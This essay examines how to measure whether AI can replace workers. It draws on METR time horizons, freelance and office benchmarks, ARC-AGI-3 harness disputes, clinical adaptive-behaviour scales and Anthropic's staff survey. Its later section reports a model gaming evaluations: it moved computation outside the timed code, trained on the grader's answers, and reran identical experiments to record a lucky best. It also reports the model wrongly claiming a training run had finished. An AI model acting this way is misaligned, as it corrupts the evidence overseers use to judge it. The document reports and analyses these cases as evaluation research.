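This model's time horizon is 2 hours 8 minutes, but it shrinks to about 26 minutes for someone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task. People often take it to mean that a model can work alone for two hours, but models usually finish much faster than people do. The model also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

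Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the newest figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR needed the harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an earlier estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

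The growth rate is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

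Analysts disagree on whether the horizons are likely too low or too high. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. METR (2026) suggested that noise in the task lengths might make the leading models' horizons about 30% too high, but could not rule out any overestimate from zero to 60%.

Equal multiples of time don't always mean equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection that no scale of AI ability, including benchmark percentages, has equal units like centimetres.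 Without equal units, a trigger can still work if everyone agrees what happens at the chosen threshold, but forecasts of when a model will reach it are less reliable.

METR doesn't treat success on long tasks as proof that a model can do a researcher's job. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model had sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, it found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

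### Freelance projects, office tasks and a small shop

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer about 11.5 hours. An agent gets the freelancer's brief and files, and human reviewers judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

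OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. six3ro's *When AI Flunks Humanity's Hardest Test* describes the tasks as coming from real professional documents and analyses instead of exam-style questions. Experienced professionals supply the tasks, and others in the same occupation compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the expert on just under half of the tasks. By December, OpenAI had reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

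In both assessments, the model must produce a finished piece of work but cannot ask the client questions or revise the work after feedback. An accountant who is given a client's receipts in order has an easier job than one who has to call the client repeatedly to get them.

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench tests whether a model can keep a business going. The model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices. Its score is the money it has at the end. The scoring needs no judges, but the human baseline for the original version came from only one person. The highest effort setting also doesn't always give a model's best performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 says in a correction that the model did best on Vending-Bench at "high" effort, not "max".

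Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the products, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and staff talked it into giving discounts and free items. Later that year, Anthropic reported that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped losing money, though staff could still talk them into bad ideas. A clinician would call this gullibility. Few AI benchmarks would have revealed it, because they don't usually include people bargaining with the model.

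The shop comes closest to what a clinician would want to know about, but it is the weakest measurement. It was a single business, its customers worked for the developer and enjoyed teasing the AI, and no human ran the same shop for comparison. The table compares all five on properties that matter in adaptive assessment.

| Measure | Typical conditions | Independence | Variety of settings | Duration |
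|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | no, self-contained tasks with clear goals | high | mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity | minutes to days of human work |
| Remote Labor Index | partly, past paid projects without a client to consult | high | many kinds of freelance computer work | often more than a day of human work |
| GDPval | partly, realistic tasks with a full brief | high | 44 occupations | usually hours of human work |
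| Vending-Bench | no, a simulation | high | one business | a simulated year |
| Anthropic's shop | yes, with real customers and money | partial, people did the physical work | one shop | about a month at first |

None of these tests does well in every column. The two with the most varied work consist of separate jobs, so a model could score well on them even if it would forget a client's instructions within days. The two that run long enough to detect such forgetting cover only snack sales.

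### Real-world performance is several things

These measures are harder to use in a contract because they can support opposite conclusions about whether AI is close to human level. In September 2025 the best model on GDPval equalled or beat professionals on almost half of the tasks. A month later the best agent on the Remote Labor Index successfully completed one project in 40. Both used professional work and compared the results with a human's. But GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index can involve video, sound or three-dimensional design, and often take longer.

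GPT-6 Astra's results also conflict. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the model can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Yet it scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, where the median project took a person 11.5 hours. If these freelance projects were like METR's tasks, a model with a horizon of about a working week should have succeeded on well over half of them.

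Even measures with the same name can give different results for the same model. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied a method similar to METR's to a different set of machine-learning tasks and got a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with METR's figure of about 12 hours. Part of the difference may arise because WeirdML used a language model's estimates of how long the tasks take people, while METR mostly timed people doing them.

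Outside software, the differences can be enormous. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. *ActiveVision*, a test in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and coding tests, solved 3 of the 85 problems, and the best model solved 9.

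The most direct evidence about everyday work comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, describes how the company's own staff use coding agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). Even within one company, an average of these results would hide most of what a manager needed to know. A clinician would face the same problem in averaging the scores of someone whose practical skills are much better than their social skills.

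Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that METR-style horizons badly overstate real ability. At 80% success, Naam put the benchmark horizon at 33 times the horizon for the same models inside OpenAI and 41 times that inside Google. In another of Naam's comparisons, a horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times as long as the one at OpenAI, which works out to about 12 minutes.

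The larger ratio is doubtful. Naam projected the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, rather than taking it from METR's tests. It is close to METR's November figure of 27 hours, but that figure is for 50% success, and the horizon at 80% should be several times shorter. If it is a fifth as long, as in the invented model above, METR's 80% horizon would be about 5.4 hours. That is still 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so Naam's ratio of 33 is more believable.

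Some of that gap may be due to the tasks rather than the models. Naam acknowledges the objection that employees sometimes give an agent a job that nobody could do, whereas test makers try to remove impossible tasks. Suppose 15% of the jobs at OpenAI were impossible. To succeed at 80% of all jobs, an agent would then need to succeed at 94% of the possible ones (0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94). Its 80% horizon would be much shorter, even though the agent was no less capable. The effect is much smaller at 50% success, because the agent would need to succeed at only 59% of the possible jobs. OpenAI's result of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's 27 hours. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is still large.

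Success rates at work also depend on what people choose to delegate. If employees hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, the success rate may stay level while the agents get much better. A falling rate could even mean that employees trust the agents with harder jobs. Any record of real work has this weakness, which benchmarks avoid by keeping the tasks fixed.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the organisation's index of benchmark results.

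### Whether the gap will last

One can reasonably argue that benchmarks already predict work well enough. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compared overall benchmark scores with METR's time horizons for 14 reasoning models. The scores accounted for 97.7% of the variation in the horizons. Donahue used this relationship to forecast a 16-hour horizon for Claude Mythos before METR had published a result, and METR later estimated the horizon at 16 hours or more.

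This is an impressive forecast of one test from others, but it doesn't show that tests can predict everyday work. Almost every measure of AI has risen over time, so any two of them will tend to rise together. METR's confidence interval for Mythos Preview was also so wide that forecasts of 10 and 50 hours would both have fallen within it. A fairer test would use benchmarks to predict how often maintainers will merge a new model's code, or how many freelance projects it will complete.

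The speed of progress on realistic work is a better argument. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its agents were handling more complex tasks and succeeding more often. It said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 46% success rate on two- to four-hour tasks without help, because human direction can make a large difference. But it suggests that judging the agents only by their unaided success underestimates how useful they are.

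Evidence that the gap is shrinking is weaker. In METR's study of maintainers, acceptance of AI code rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores did, which would mean the gap is widening. But the result was only marginally significant, and when METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4 points with a standard error of 12, so the gap could be widening or narrowing. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the results. If training keeps favouring checkable tasks, test scores may continue to rise faster than performance on work that needs judgement.

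Test scores and everyday performance currently differ enough to clearly matter for a trigger about replacing workers. Models with excellent benchmark results still fail too many ordinary jobs for the scores alone to show whether they can replace workers. This difference may not last for the length of a contract that runs until the 2030s, and the gap could become too small to justify months of observation. The parties could check by repeating a study like METR's with each new model. METR needed only four maintainers and 95 problems to find that passing the tests was a poor guide to whether code was acceptable.

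## Help, tools and the choice of human comparison

On the Vineland, a boy whose father always rinses his hair gets no points for washing it. An AI agent also gets help. The software around the model may store its notes, people may check its work, and the model may have several tries at the same job. Anyone writing a trigger based on everyday work has to specify which of these count as help, because the same model can look much better or worse depending on what counts.

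### Rating the help a person needs

Clinicians measure help with a separate instrument, the Supports Intensity Scale. AAIDD introduced levels of support in 1992 but had no good way to measure them, so it developed the scale from 1998 to 2003 and launched it in 2004. Under the rules in AAIDD's *Supports Intensity Scale Scoring Clarifications & Frequently Asked Questions* (2008), an interviewer asks at least two people how often the person would need help with each activity, how long that help would take on a day when it was needed, and what kind of help it would be.

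| Rating | How often | Time on such a day | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | less than monthly or never | none | none |
| 1 | at least monthly | under 30 minutes | monitoring |
| 2 | at least weekly | 30 minutes to under 2 hours | prompting by word or gesture |
| 3 | at least daily | 2 to under 4 hours | partial physical assistance |
| 4 | at least hourly | 4 hours or more | full physical assistance |

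Only help that most adults would not need counts, so calling a plumber wouldn't raise anyone's score. According to AAIDD's *SIS-A FFR fact sheet* (2017), the score for an activity is the sum of the three ratings. Someone who needs help with their clothes every day (3), for about 45 minutes (2), in the form of partial physical assistance (3), would score 8 out of 12.

The interviewer rates every activity, including those the person has never tried. Daniel, the invented man who can cook but never does, gets zero for cooking on the Vineland. The Supports Intensity Scale measures how much help he would need if he cooked regularly over the next few months, which might be none. An assessor could rate an AI model the same way for a job that nobody has given it, but the rating would be a forecast.

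The scale treats help from people and help from tools differently. The rating includes help a person needs even if a colleague or relative reliably provides it for free. But assessors rate people with the technology they regularly use, and ignore technology they don't yet have. AAIDD gives the example of a man who would need less help to get into public buildings if he had a motorised wheelchair, but whose rating doesn't change until he has one.

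These distinctions are precise enough for officials to use. Washington State Legislature's *WAC 388-828-4080* (2007) specifies the type, frequency and daily time of support as the measures of a person's needs. An AI trigger could specify the same three measures.

### The same questions for an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent processes a firm's invoices, and a clerk looks over each batch. The clerk does this every hour but spends only 25 minutes a day on it, so the agent scores 4 for frequency, 1 for time and 1 for type of help, a total of 6. A second agent works alone except once a month, when an accountant spends four hours doing the monthly tax return for it. If doing the task for the agent counts as full assistance, the second agent scores 1 for frequency, 4 for time and 4 for type of help, a total of 9.

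The second agent has the higher score but takes up only four hours of human time a month, while the first takes up more than eight hours over 20 working days. A trigger about replacing workers should therefore keep the three answers separate and record the total hours.

An AI capability threshold should not count all human review as help. Employees have managers, and programmers routinely check each other's code. Under the clinical rule, checking should count against the AI only if a competent human in the same job would not need it. In Anthropic's office shop, by contrast, people restocked the shelves for Claude, which is full physical assistance.

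Repeated attempts are harder to classify. If an agent has an even chance of success each time and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one success in four tries is

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%.

But somebody has to recognise the successful attempt. Suppose the job takes a person two hours and checking an attempt takes 30 minutes. A reviewer who stops at the first good attempt will check about two on average and spend nearly an hour, almost half the time the job takes. If software can do the checking, the extra attempts cost only money. But METR's maintainers rejected much of the code that had passed automatic tests, so a person may still need to review attempts that pass a software check.

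### Two scores for the same model

The software around a model can make a large difference to its score on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The set-ups differ mainly in memory. Only the adapted one keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it also summarises older material when the record gets too long.

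OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for the adapted figure, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company trains its models to use these memory features and turns them on in its own products. Without them, the model had to work out the game again at every move. With them, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Human players remember why they made their last move, so it seems odd to compare them with a model that has been prevented from doing the same.

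ARC Prize's main argument for the standard figure is that a standardised approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between companies fair, as it said in a reply to OpenAI reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these minimal conditions.

Another argument is that clever software can contain its designers' intelligence. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes hiring researchers to build software around three of the public games and then trying it on the rest. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. This is a good reason to exclude software written for the test, but a weaker reason to exclude OpenAI's memory features, which are useful in any long task.

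TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the similar 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra belonged to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted set-up with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard set-up. TNW took this to show how much the software contributed, but it could equally show that forgetting was the model's main difficulty on the standard set-up. TNW also acknowledged that any developer can use the same features. Few customers would have a reason to work without these features, since they also made the test cheaper: the best adapted run cost about $19,000, and the best standard one $26,000.

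The standard set-up is not entirely neutral, because it lowers some models' scores more than others. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without, a much bigger drop than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard set-up with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2's 100%. That table doesn't label the set-ups, but both scores presumably come from adapted ones. If so, which of the two models scores higher depends on the set-up.

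Under the clinical rule about technology in regular use, a trigger based on what customers can get a system to do should use the 100% figure. The 70.3% figure is useful for comparing models with the same minimal memory. A contract could define the system as the model plus the software its developer normally supplies, excluding anything written for the assessment.

That definition would need regular reassessment. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 running with the company's own software, while ARC Prize lists the model at 30.16%. The company was promoting its product, but if the result is even roughly right, new third-party software could take an unchanged model across a threshold. Developers also build good outside ideas into later models. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of prompting a model to reason step by step, which began as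 a way to get more out of GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

Tools that a model makes for itself are easier to judge, because a person who writes their own checklist gets full credit for the work they do with it. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, it built a maze solver for one game and added programs to handle fighting and moving guards. ARC Prize treats these runs as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. That suits a comparison with those testers, but not one with office workers, most of whom have a computer.

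### A workplace rebuilt around AI

An employer can also change the job instead of the software. Suppose an insurer's AI agent settles 60% of claims without help. The insurer replaces its free-text claim form with tick boxes and writes down rules that staff knew but had never recorded, and the agent then settles 90% without help. The agent is no more capable than before, but it needs less help from people.

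A ramp has the same effect for someone who uses a wheelchair. It doesn't change what their body can do, but it lets them get into a building without asking anyone for help. If only one library has a ramp, they are independent only there, but if every public building has one, they are independent in general, and testing them on stairs would measure something that no longer matters much in their life. Because people have a right to get into the building, nobody needs to decide how much of their independence is due to the ramp. But if an AI trigger depends on what the AI itself can do, someone does need to decide how much of its performance is due to the help it gets.

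Changes that employers make once and can easily copy, like the tick boxes, are similar to ramps. Once most insurers have made them, they are part of the ordinary working environment, and the agent should get credit for all 90%. If the insurer instead employs people to retype every claim into a form the agent can read, that is continuing help, and their hours should count. The insurer might also have raised the figure by sending the hard claims to another department. An assessor could check this by trying the same agent at a similar company that hasn't reorganised.

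Whether the AI or the office improved may matter less for a contract that divides money, because an owner who can run the business with a tenth of the staff gains about as much either way. It matters more for a safety framework that depends on whether AI could replace a particular research team, because the answer may change from no to yes after a few months of reorganisation.

### Which human to compare it with

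A score for everyday functioning also needs a comparison group. The Vineland compares people with others their own age. The Supports Intensity Scale compares them with 1,300 people aged 16 to 72 with intellectual and developmental disabilities, according to AAIDD's *SIS-A, SIS for Adults*. An average score on that scale therefore means average needs among people with these disabilities, and most other adults would need far less support. This comparison is sensible for planning services, but it would badly mislead anyone who took "average" to mean average for the general population.

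An AI model has no age group or population of peers, so a trigger has to choose a human. An invented set of 100 research tasks shows how much the choice can matter:

| Human comparison | Tasks completed | Does an AI that completes 70 match it? |
|---|---|---|
| a well-educated adult without research training | 20 | yes |
| an entry-level researcher | 55 | yes |
| a median professional researcher | 75 | no |
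| a whole research staff, counting a task if anyone can do it | 98 | no |

Each comparison has its own problems. A well-educated adult is a low standard in any one specialism but a demanding one if the AI has to match that adult at everything. Employers hire entry-level researchers partly for what they will learn, so an AI that equals one today but doesn't learn will be behind within a year. A standard set at the median professional would exclude half of all professionals, even though they keep their jobs. A company's whole staff can do things that no member can do alone, and that standard rises whenever the company hires somebody with a new skill.

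"Anything a human can do" is a higher standard than it sounds because it requires AI to match the best person in every field, which no single person can do. But matching the average person may be too low a bar, because a small number of exceptional people do much of the work that would make advanced AI valuable or dangerous if it could do the same.

ARC Prize's own human figures show how far a group can exceed its members. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, an interview about the earlier ARC-AGI-2 test, the average person scored 66%, but the answers of five to ten people together included a correct one to every question. That is about what one would expect if people's mistakes were scattered. With five people who are each right 66% of the time, the chance that at least one is right is

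1 − 0.34⁵ ≈ 99.5%.

As with an agent's repeated attempts, somebody would still have to pick out the right answer.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 games has a similar basis. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize could include it if at least two completed it. The baseline for the number of moves is the median among people who finished the level. If four of the ten finish a level, in 20, 30, 50 and 90 moves, the baseline is 50, because ARC Prize takes the higher of the two middle values when the number of finishers is even. An AI that needs 50 moves then gets full marks, although seven of the ten people either needed more moves or never finished.

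An AI that needs more moves loses marks quickly, because the score for a level is the square of the baseline divided by the number of moves. Someone who takes 100 moves on that level gets

(50 / 100)² = 25%.

This helps explain why OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games, even though people can solve all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, which is far below a perfect score but fairly close to the average tester's.

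GPT-6.2 Astra's scores of 70.3% and 100% are both above 48%. They come from private games, which are harder for people too, so the average tester would probably not have scored above 48% on those. The dispute over the two set-ups hardly matters if the standard is an average person, because the model passes with either, but the set-up decides the result if the standard is a perfect score.

Choosing a less skilled person for the comparison makes a threshold easier to reach if AI has to match that person, but usually harder if AI has to help them do something, because the AI then has to supply more of the skill. Anthropic has a threshold of each kind for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns helping people with basic technical training. The other covers novel weapons and concerns whether AI could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

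### When the human baseline moves

Norms go out of date even when the comparison group stays the same. Through much of the twentieth century, average performance on IQ tests rose by roughly three points a decade in the United States and by similar amounts in many other countries. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. In some countries it has since slowed or reversed. To account for it, test publishers periodically renorm their tests by giving them to a new sample and resetting the average to 100.

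If average scores rise three points a decade, the average person would score 106 on a test with 20-year-old norms. Someone who scored 74 on that test would get about 68 on a renormed version and fall below a cutoff of 70, although nothing about them had changed. Renorming would nearly triple the share of people below the cutoff, from about 0.8% to 2.3%.

Human baselines for AI have a similar problem, because the humans now work with AI. Suppose a researcher completed 10 experiments a month in 2023 and completes 20 in 2026 with an AI assistant. An AI that completes 15 on its own exceeds the 2023 baseline but not the 2026 one. If the trigger always compares the AI with current researchers, each better assistant raises the standard the AI has to meet.

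Some frameworks fix the baseline in the past. OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement compares against how its researchers worked in 2024. For novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a team without the model would have to recruit a rare specialist, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a new model could appear to add little simply because earlier models had already made specialists' knowledge easy to get.

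Comparing AI with people who use the tools of a fixed year is better for detecting how much AI has changed the pace of research or the danger from misuse. It is less suitable for deciding whether AI can replace workers, because an employer in 2026 has to choose between AI alone and a person who uses AI. That second standard rises as AI improves, and AI alone meets it once people add nothing to what the AI does. This could happen very late, so a trigger meant to give early warning should use a fixed year.

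Fixed baselines become harder to check over time. A test publisher can recruit a new sample of people, but an AI company can't recruit people who still work as researchers did in 2023. Researchers who agree to work without AI may be out of practice, and the old tasks may no longer resemble the job. Companies that want to use a past year as a baseline therefore need good records from that year of how long the work took and who did it.

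The reliable and fair measurement that premise 3 requires seems achievable for help. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ because the set-ups differ, and a contract can say in advance which software, how many attempts and how many hours of human help it allows. The human comparison is harder to agree on, because no measurement can show which one is right. Unlike clinicians, who know which age group a 25-year-old belongs to, the parties to an AI trigger have to negotiate which human and which year to use. They will probably find this easier before either side can tell which choice would favour it.

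## Who reports on everyday performance

After the parties to a trigger have agreed on how much help to allow and which human to compare the AI with, somebody still has to report what the AI does from day to day. Clinicians have this problem with every adaptive scale, and they know a good deal about the errors informants make.

### Disagreement, memory and motive

People who know the same child often rate that child differently. *Child/Adolescent Behavioral and Emotional Problems* (Achenbach, McConaughy and Howell, 1987) combined 119 studies in which several people rated the same children. The average correlation was 0.60 between people in similar roles, such as two parents, and 0.28 between people in different roles, such as a parent and a teacher. These ratings were of emotional and behavioural problems. Agreement about adaptive behaviour is probably better, because it is easier to see whether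 a girl ties her shoes than whether she is anxious.

Disagreement remains even with a good adaptive scale such as the Vineland-3, where two interviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.79. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 15, the differences between them have a standard deviation of

15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.79)) ≈ 9.7.

About 30% of people would then get two scores at least 10 points apart. Some disagreement between informants is useful, because they see the person in different places. A boy may dress himself after swimming at school but let his mother dress him at home. Both informants are then right, and averaging their answers would hide the difference between school and home, which is what the clinician most needs to know.

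Memory is another problem. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability. The disability has to begin in childhood or adolescence, so a psychologist may need to ask a mother what her son, now a 45-year-old prisoner, could do at 17. There seems to be little direct evidence on how accurate such ratings are, but related research gives reason for doubt. Henry and colleagues (1994), in *On the "Remembrance of Things Past"*, questioned about a thousand 18-year-olds whom researchers had followed since birth. The participants remembered facts such as changes of address fairly well, but remembered family conflict and their own past feelings poorly.

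People who report on AI don't have to remember as far back, but AI changes faster. An engineer reporting in autumn who last gave a model a difficult job in spring may be describing a system that nobody uses anymore.

Some informants also have a reason to mislead. Doane and Salekin (2009), in *Susceptibility of Current Adaptive Behavior Measures to Feigned Deficits*, told people to feign adaptive deficits on standard scales and found that they could. In the invented example of Marta, moving six of 20 answers by one step changed her score by eight points, enough to cross the usual cutoff.

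People can hide deficits as well as invent them. The anthropologist Robert Edgerton's *The Cloak of Competence* (1967) describes former patients of a California institution who worked hard to pass as ordinary, often with help from a friend or employer. If a clinician had asked only the former patients how they were managing, they would have said they were managing well.

### How clinicians check informants

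Clinicians usually question several informants, preferably people who know the person from different settings. This helps only as far as the informants make different mistakes. Suppose each one's rating is typically 8 points off. If their errors are independent, the average of four ratings is typically 8 / √4 = 4 points off. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because all four are relatives who want the same outcome, it is

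8 × √((1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4) ≈ 6.3

points off, and no number of extra relatives would bring it below about 5.7.

Clinicians also look for school reports, job evaluations and medical files, which other people wrote before anyone had a reason to exaggerate. In the Vineland interview, a clinician can ask Marta's sister what Marta does on a normal Saturday. The clinician scores the answer, so the sister would find it harder to aim for a particular score than if she filled in the ratings.

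Where the informant observed the person also matters. DSM-5 says that adaptive functioning is hard to assess in a controlled setting such as a prison, and recommends getting evidence from outside that setting where possible. A guard may truthfully report that a prisoner gets up on time, eats regularly and stays out of debt, but the prison arranges most of that. A developer's demonstration has the same weakness, because the developer's own staff choose the tasks and prepare the files.

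These safeguards make a false report harder to keep up, because it has to match the files and what other people say, though they don't make an informant honest.

### Anthropic's staff as informants

AI developers have also started to rely on informants, largely because their tests stopped being useful. In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos Preview met its automated research threshold, which concerns AI that can replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic had been using a set of research tasks to rule out that a model met the threshold. It reported in the system card that Mythos Preview had exceeded top human performance on these tasks, so they no longer gave any evidence that the model fell short. In one task, Anthropic equated making a program run 300 times faster with 40 hours of human work, and the model made it run 399 times faster.

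The model also cheated on two tasks in ways Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In one, it moved the computation out of the part of the program that the test timed. In the other, it found the grader's answers and trained a forecasting model on them. Anthropic left these attempts out of the scores.

The company instead relied mainly on what its staff had seen while using the model every day. It surveyed 18 of them. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on the software around it. If the 18 were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, the share who agreed with that one person could be anywhere from almost none to about 27%. The main weaknesses that they reported, compared with an entry-level colleague, were:

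- managing its own work on ambiguous, week-long tasks
- understanding the organisation's priorities
- taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing
- checking its work
- following instructions
- judging how well the evidence supports a belief

Much of this list could come from an assessment of adaptive functioning. Managing one's own work is self-direction, which AAIDD counts among the conceptual skills. The trial version of the Vineland also rates self-management at work. Research taste has no obvious counterpart on the clinical scales, since nobody needs it to live independently.

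In one of Anthropic's examples, an employee asked the model for a technical tutorial and twice asked it to check the facts, but still found errors. In the same session, the model reported that a training run had finished because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. In another example, the model had finished speeding up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded a lucky result as a new best. With ordinary random noise, the chance that at least one of 100 identical runs comes out two standard deviations better than average is about 90%.

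These cases convincingly describe a bad colleague, but Anthropic chose them because they were representative and easy to share, and they don't show how often such behaviour occurs. Anthropic also used Claude to find and summarise them, with people checking the results, which is a little like asking a patient to select the evidence of their own difficulties.

Staff had also overestimated the model. In the first weeks, some claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than claimed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had given it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had investigated only the positive claims, which would tend to make the model look worse.

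### What was wrong with the survey

METR had already criticised a similar survey of 16 staff about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Its main complaint was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as under 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

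Respondents could also infer the expected answer from the wording. Anthropic told them that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and in the most important question it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. A clinician who introduced a Vineland interview this way would be coaching the informant.

Five of the 16 participants first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had wrongly counted the missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of them.

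Following up on only one kind of answer can distort a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose a follow-up conversation changes one mind in five, whichever side the person starts on. If five people say yes and 11 say no, talking to all 16 would leave about six saying yes, while talking only to the five would leave four. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic didn't follow up, although it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers.

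METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, more finely graded answers and details of how long each person had used the model. It also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their work, because of its own experiments with programmers. In one of them, in 2025, 16 experienced developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had been about 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed. This makes it hard to interpret the estimates of Anthropic's technical staff, who said on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI.

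METR concluded that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's finding of very low risk if it had seen only the original report. It accepted the finding because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of reports that anyone had automated a field of research with the model.

### A judgement that is hard to explain

Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview ultimately rested on one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the company's safety framework. The officer talked to employees, watched how research was going and judged that the model was not close to replacing employees, especially senior ones. Anthropic called this an informed decision but admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", because the model did so well on any task clear enough to serve as a test.

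Later models have not made the decision easier. In the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic again concluded that the model was below the threshold, because it saw no sustained doubling of progress due to AI and the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. It also referred to its August risk report, in which it was less confident than before. Its most concrete tests no longer distinguished between models, and it saw early signs of possible acceleration.

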